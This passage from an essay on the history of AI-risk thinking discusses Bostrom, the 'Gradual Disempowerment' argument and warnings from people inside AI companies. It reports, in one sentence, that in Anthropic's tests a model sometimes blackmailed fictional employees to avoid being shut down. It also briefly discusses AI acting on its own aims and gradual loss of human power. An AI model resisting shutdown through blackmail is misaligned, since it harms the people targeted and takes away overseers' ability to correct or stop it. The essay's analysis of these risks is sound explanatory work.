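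Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) considers how competition might play out if uploaded and artificial minds could copy themselves freely. Those that spent time on friendship, humour or music would lose ground to those that only worked, and some might replace parts of themselves with efficient modules until they were no longer conscious. The economy could go on growing with nobody there to enjoy it. Bostrom thought that only a power able to coordinate the whole world could reliably prevent this. Many of the 1990s critics would have found that remedy alarming, and Noble and Dery would surely have asked who would run it.

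Later researchers have applied the argument about competition to ordinary institutions. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As machines take over these roles, institutions will have less reason to listen to people, even if no machine ever disobeys an order. This argument leads to the same concern Dery had about the people left behind, but for a different reason. It also shows a weakness in Moravec's plan to tax the robots, because people who lose their jobs might also lose the power to insist on the tax.

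Bostrom accepted some of the criticism of style. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he avoided the word "singularity", which he said had picked up an "almost millenarian" aura of utopian ideas, but he kept the argument that a highly intelligent machine could pursue almost any goal.

### Warnings from inside the companies

The people who build AI systems now give some of these warnings themselves. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asked readers to imagine a country of geniuses in a data centre and listed what a government should fear from it, beginning with the possibility that the machines would act on aims of their own. He argued that this was possible but not inevitable. As evidence he cited his company's own tests, in which its model Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down. Amodei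 shared the critics' objection to thinking about the risks in a quasi-religious way, but he still thought the danger was real.

About two weeks later Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter in which he wrote that "the world is in peril". He blamed a set of connected crises, not AI alone, and said people's wisdom would have to grow as fast as their power. He hoped to study poetry. His diagnosis is close to Midgley's and his next step is close to Hayles's, although he had spent his career on the engineering that both of them left out.

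Amodei also suggested in his essay that stories might add to the danger. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including many stories in which machines rebel, and these might shape a model's expectations of itself and so make it more likely to rebel. Hayles had wanted people to read science fiction carefully in order to choose their future. If Amodei is right, the machines are learning from the same books, and engineers who want to control them will have to consider how those stories affect them.
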